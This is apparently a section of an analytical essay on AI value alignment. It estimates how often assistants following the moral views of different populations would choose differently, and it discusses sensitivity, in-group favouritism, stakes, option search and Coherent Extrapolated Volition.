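The next table gives the rates for majority-following systems. The totals in the last row come from multiplying each rate by the share of chats it applies to.

| Kind of decision | Sweden and Indonesia (low, middle, high) | Democrats and Republicans (low, middle, high) | Basis |
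|---|---|---|---|
| No moral content | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | By definition |
| Shared rules | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | Assumed |
| Trade-offs of degree | 20%, 31%, 45% | 8%, 20%, 31% | Assumed gaps of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 for the countries, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the parties |
| Contested personal morality | 28%, 56%, 67% | 15%, 30%, 55% | The middle figures come from Pew; the low ones are half the middle |
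| Allocation between groups | 0%, 20%, 50% | 0%, 20%, 50% | Guesses |
| **All chats** | **0.3%, 2.2%, 9.8%** | **0.1%, 1.4%, 7.3%** | |

For Sweden and Indonesia, the middle total is

1% × 56% + 5% × 31% + 0.5% × 20% ≈ 2.2%

The low rates for contested morality reflect that everyday questions, such as whether someone spends too much on games, may divide people less than the questions pollsters choose. The high rate for the countries includes divorce as a sixth disagreement, because Indonesians are almost evenly split on it. The high rate for the parties comes from Gallup.

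The contested rates also depend on the assumption that people who think an act is wrong want the AI to discourage it or decline to help, but many don't. A system that helped everyone with divorce papers, regardless of local views on divorce, would vary less between countries than these rates suggest.

The low and high totals are extreme because they require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. Under the middle estimates, the two systems would agree in about 98 or 99 chats out of 100. Systems serving a typical pair of countries, with a gap of 0.5 on trade-offs and opposing majorities on 32% of contested acts, would choose differently in about 1.4% of chats, the same as systems serving the two American parties.

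Agreement is so high mainly because most chats have nothing to do with morality. In the middle scenario, 8.5% of chats do, and in those the systems serving the two countries would choose differently 26% of the time, and those serving the parties 16% of the time. Someone who uses AI to fix spreadsheets would hardly notice which population it served, but someone who regularly asks it for advice about family life might.

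A small percentage can still mean many decisions. People were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. If 1.4% of those messages required a choice that two populations would make differently, that would be about 250 million messages a week.

### If the systems follow individual users

The rates are slightly higher if the system follows each user's own view. With the middle shares, a random Swede and Indonesian would want different choices in about 2.8% of chats, and a random Democrat and Republican in about 2.5%. The rates for contested acts are the individual rates in the survey table. The rates for trade-offs, 38% for the countries and 35% for the parties, come from the bell-curve assumptions. The rates for shared rules (5%) and allocation (40%) are guesses.

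Most of this divergence would exist even if the populations did not differ. Two people from the same country would want different choices in about 2.1% of chats, and two supporters of the same party in about 2.3%. Being from different countries adds about 0.6 percentage points, and supporting different parties adds about 0.2. A developer who wants to respect users' ethics would gain more by finding out what each user thinks than by building separate versions for Democrats and Republicans.

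Current assistants may already be closer to this rule than to following a majority. Huang and colleagues found that Claude supported the user's values, mildly or strongly, in about 43% of subjective conversations, eight times as often as it resisted them. Much of that support may have been for uncontroversial aims such as clear writing, so the finding doesn't show that Claude would follow users' values on abortion or divorce.

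### Which assumption matters most

The table shows how the total for majority-following systems changes when one assumption moves from its low value to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Assumption that changes | Sweden and Indonesia | Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chats with a trade-off (1% to 15%) | 1.0% to 5.3% | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| Share of chats on contested personal morality (0.2% to 3%) | 1.8% to 3.3% | 1.1% to 2.0% |
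| How often the majorities differ on trade-offs | 1.6% to 2.9% | 0.8% to 2.0% |
| How often the majorities differ on contested acts | 1.9% to 2.3% | 1.2% to 1.6% |
| Share of chats on allocation (0.1% to 2%) | 2.1% to 2.5% | 1.3% to 1.7% |
| How often the majorities differ on allocation | 2.1% to 2.4% | 1.3% to 1.5% |

The share of chats that involve a trade-off affects the estimate far more than any other input, and it is also one of the least certain. Better polling on abortion or homosexuality, the acts on which moral surveys concentrate, would barely narrow the estimate's range.

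A more useful study could take a random sample of real AI chats, with the users' permission and without identifying details, and ask people in two countries or parties what the AI should have done in each chat. The share of chats on which the two majorities differed would measure the divergence rate directly. This would replace most of the assumptions made here, including the five kinds of decision.

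## Why the estimate could be too low or too high

The middle estimates are 2.2% of chats for systems serving Sweden and Indonesia and 1.4% for systems serving the two American parties. They count every chat as equally important and assume that the moral questions people bring to AI are much like those in polls. Both simplifications could hide serious conflict. But the estimates could also be too high, because surveys record quick verdicts. People may be more tolerant than those verdicts suggest, or may agree more after reflection.

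### Favouring one's own people

Two populations can share a principle that leads them to conflicting choices. Suppose Swedes and Indonesians both believe that people should put their compatriots first. A survey would record this as agreement. But suppose each population had its own AI system, and each system had to divide $1,000 between a Swede and an Indonesian. If each gave its users' compatriot 63%, the average share for the closer person in Cappelen and colleagues' study of universalism, the Swede would get $630 from the Swedish system and $370 from the Indonesian one. If only one person could have the money, the systems would choose differently every time.

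This favouritism can be a moral view and not just selfishness. *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1984), is a well-known defence of it. According to Gary Gutting's summary in The Dish's *The Morality Of Patriotism* (2012), MacIntyre thinks morality grows out of the life of a particular community, so living morally requires loyalty to that community. Most people who favour their own group in surveys also seem to think doing so is right, and a faithful system would have to respect that.

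The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, compares loyalty to one's family or community to egoism. Two complete egoists have the same outlook, but they conflict because each wants everything for himself. Milder loyalties can cause the same kind of conflict.

The systems conflict only when they act for rival sides. If an Indonesian shopkeeper asks whether to hire his nephew, both can tell him that family comes first. But they will pursue opposite outcomes when they negotiate fishing quotas for their two countries.

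Ordinary chats rarely involve such contests. Even if every allocation decision in the middle estimate were a contest of this kind, and the systems always differed, the totals would rise only to 2.6% for the countries and 1.8% for the parties. But these contests could make up most of the work of AI agents that bargain for governments or companies.

### Frequency and stakes

A rare decision can matter more than thousands of routine ones. Suppose two systems agree on 9,999 decisions that matter equally and differ on one that matters 10,000 times as much as any of the others. Their divergence rate is 0.01%, but it would be about 50% if each decision were weighted by how much it matters.

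Moral decisions probably matter more than average, since advice about ending a marriage has larger consequences than help converting a recipe. If each chat with moral content counted ten times as much as one without, the middle estimates would rise to about 13% for the countries and 8% for the parties. No weight could raise them above 26% and 16%, the rates among moral chats alone, unless the systems also disagreed more often on the most important moral questions. That could happen if governments used the systems to help draft laws on abortion or euthanasia.

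In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) take this argument further, to the distant future. They argue that people who agree about nearly everything today could still want very different futures. They imagine two moral views that each rank improvements to the world. Both put curing easily treatable diseases first and ending extreme poverty next, but their rankings eventually diverge. If only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what each view values, a single disagreement far down the lists could deprive either side of most of that value. That condition is far from certain, and someone who would be content with any peaceful, prosperous future would lose little.

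### Questions that no survey has settled

Advanced AI may raise some questions so unfamiliar that many people have no view on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of digital minds designed to enjoy serving people and never complain. Some people may see nothing wrong with this, and others may think it worse than ordinary servitude because the servants can't object. It would be hard to predict which side a population would take from its attitudes to divorce or gambling.

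People may also agree about the danger from AI but disagree about what future they want once it has passed. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) contrasts people who want the future to keep recognizably human values with people who would welcome successors very unlike us. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a survey about catastrophe would not measure their disagreement.

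New questions may divide people within each population more than they divide populations from each other. If two countries were both split almost evenly on digital minds, a gap of a few percentage points could put their majorities on opposite sides, and the estimate would overstate how different the populations were.

### Choosing the best of many options

The estimate treats most decisions as a choice between two options, such as helping or refusing. A more capable system might compare 1,000 plans for looking after an elderly parent and pick the best. The chance that two systems pick different plans rises with the number of plans, even if the populations they serve value the plans similarly.

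Suppose two populations each score every plan, the scores follow a bell curve, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. If each population's AI system picks the plan that population scores highest, the two systems choose differently about 14% of the time when there are two plans and roughly 60% of the time when there are 1,000. At a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 33% and about 95%.

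But they may lose little by each other's standards. If a plan scores *x* standard deviations above average for the first population, and the correlation is *r*, its expected score for the second is

*r* × *x*

The best of 1,000 plans scores about 3.24 on average by the first population's measure. With a correlation of 0.9, that plan scores 0.9 × 3.24, or about 2.92, by the second population's measure. The second population's own favourite also scores about 3.24, so the second population would lose only a tenth of the possible gain over an average plan if the first population's favourite were chosen. A plan scoring 2.92 would rank about third out of 1,000.

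| Number of plans | Best plan for the first population, by its own measure | The same plan by the second population's measure, correlation 0.9 | The same plan by the second population's measure, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 2.43 |

Under these assumptions, searching more plans helps both populations. At a correlation of 0.5, the second population gets only half the gain it could have had, but it still does better when the first population's system searches a million plans than when it searches ten.

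*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains why the best option on one measure is rarely the best on a related one. Height helps in basketball, but so do strength and agility. Far more people are fairly tall than extremely tall, so the most agile fairly tall person is probably more agile than the most agile extremely tall person. Similarly, the plan that the first population likes best probably gets part of its score from features that the second population doesn't care about.

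The realistic correlation is hard to determine. The percentages who object have a correlation of about 0.47 between Sweden and Indonesia, across the nine acts in that estimate, and about 0.54 between Democrats and Republicans, across ten acts. Pollsters choose these acts partly because people disagree about them, so the correlation across ordinary plans is probably higher. However, plans that reach a shortlist may divide people more than plans in general. A reader of Lewis's essay notes that maths and verbal scores on an American admissions test rise together overall but can have a negative correlation within a school, because schools tend to select students with similar totals. Similarly, if every plan on a shortlist is good overall, one that does better on family duty may have to do worse on independence.

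### When the reassuring result breaks down

The estimate depends heavily on the scores following a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme scores are much more common, and a few of them can decide which option wins. Suppose two populations give the same bell-shaped scores to 998 of 1,000 plans. The other two plans also start with shared scores, but the first population adds 5 points to one and subtracts 5 from the other, and the second population does the reverse. The correlation across all 1,000 plans is still about 0.9. But the first population's favourite is now usually the plan that the second hates and scores roughly 5 standard deviations below average, instead of 2.92 above.

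A high correlation across familiar options therefore can't rule out a disastrous choice. The risk grows if the system can consider options unlike any that people have judged. Carlsmith describes the worry that two sets of values may agree over a limited range of options but disagree when a powerful system searches a much larger range. He adds that the argument isn't airtight, because its supporters need to say more about when and why the values would stop agreeing.

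Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, applies Lewis's idea to happiness and then to morality. He argues that moral systems agree about stealing from the poor and giving to charity because people developed all of them to fit the same familiar cases, but that they lead to completely different worlds when taken to extremes. He compares them to train lines that share a route through the middle of a city and end in opposite suburbs. He also doubts that Lewis's picture fits morality. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but a religious believer would see a universe converted into blissful nervous tissue as an abomination, not as a close second to paradise.

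Alexander's examples are philosophical theories, and few people follow a theory to its conclusion. A system that reflected the values of ordinary Swedes or Indonesians would presumably avoid extremes, as they do. The danger is greater if developers reduce a population's ethics to a simple score and build a system to maximize it.

### Quick answers and tolerance

People often answer survey questions in seconds, so some of the measured disagreement may come from a lack of thought. Careless answers usually make groups look more alike, however, and they exaggerate disagreement only when they push the groups in different directions. This happens, for example, when people repeat their party's slogan but would give a more moderate answer after considering a real case.

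Tolerance is a stronger reason to think the estimate is too high, since people who think an act is wrong may still want an assistant to help others with it. If both populations took this attitude to every contested act, the middle estimates would fall to about 1.7% for the countries and 1.1% for the parties. Most of the estimated divergence would remain because it comes from trade-offs, where the system has to recommend something. If one population is more tolerant than the other, tolerance would remove only some of the disagreement over contested acts.

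Systems with different ethics could also reach agreements. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person who cares mostly about litter and agrees to recycle if a person who cares mostly about recycling stops littering, which both think makes the world better. Such deals are harder when two groups care about the same question but want incompatible answers, such as which god a community should worship. Bargaining also creates an opportunity for threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who cares about them.

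### Whether reflection would bring people together

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the most ambitious hope for agreement in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense Fred wants box B.

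Yudkowsky allowed for the possibility that people would continue to disagree. In his proposal, the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohered, and it would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent a disaster. A strong, consistent wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Where wishes remained unpredictable, which he called "spread", the AI would leave options open. He accepted that enough spread would defeat the proposal, because nobody could then say what humanity wanted.

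Yudkowsky's best argument is that enemies might agree on this procedure even if they agreed on little else. If religious extremists were building a powerful AI and feared making a terrible mistake, he would advise them not to trust their present opinions completely, and they would give him the same advice. But each side may accept the procedure because it expects the result to favor its own values, so their agreement doesn't show that their values would converge.

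Reflection could instead drive people apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to two people walking from the same spot, who must still be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by ten degrees, they will be less than two metres apart after the short walk and about 17 miles apart after the long one. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. If there are objective moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, reflection may bring their views together. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people who discovered such truths might find them too strange to act on.

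*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, includes the objection that coherence gets harder the further one extrapolates. It also includes the suggestion that an AI should first find what people agree on now and extrapolate only from that. This would preserve existing agreement at the start, but it might also preserve shared mistakes. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He points to two kinds of utilitarian who read the same blogs and think in similar ways. At the extreme, those who want as much happiness as possible seek a universe full of bliss, while those who want above all to end suffering seek an empty one.

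Nobody has tested how prolonged reflection affects the moral gap between two populations. Education is a poor proxy for reflection, because schools teach opinions as well as reasoning.

Present-day assistants don't need to settle this dispute to be faithful. Yudkowsky himself says that a person helping a friend shouldn't go beyond conclusions the friend would readily accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would regard their perfectly reflective selves as alien and ignore their advice. An assistant that followed Yudkowsky's rule could tell Fred which box holds the diamond. If Fred heard the arguments about divorce and still disagreed, the assistant would have to act on the view he actually holds.
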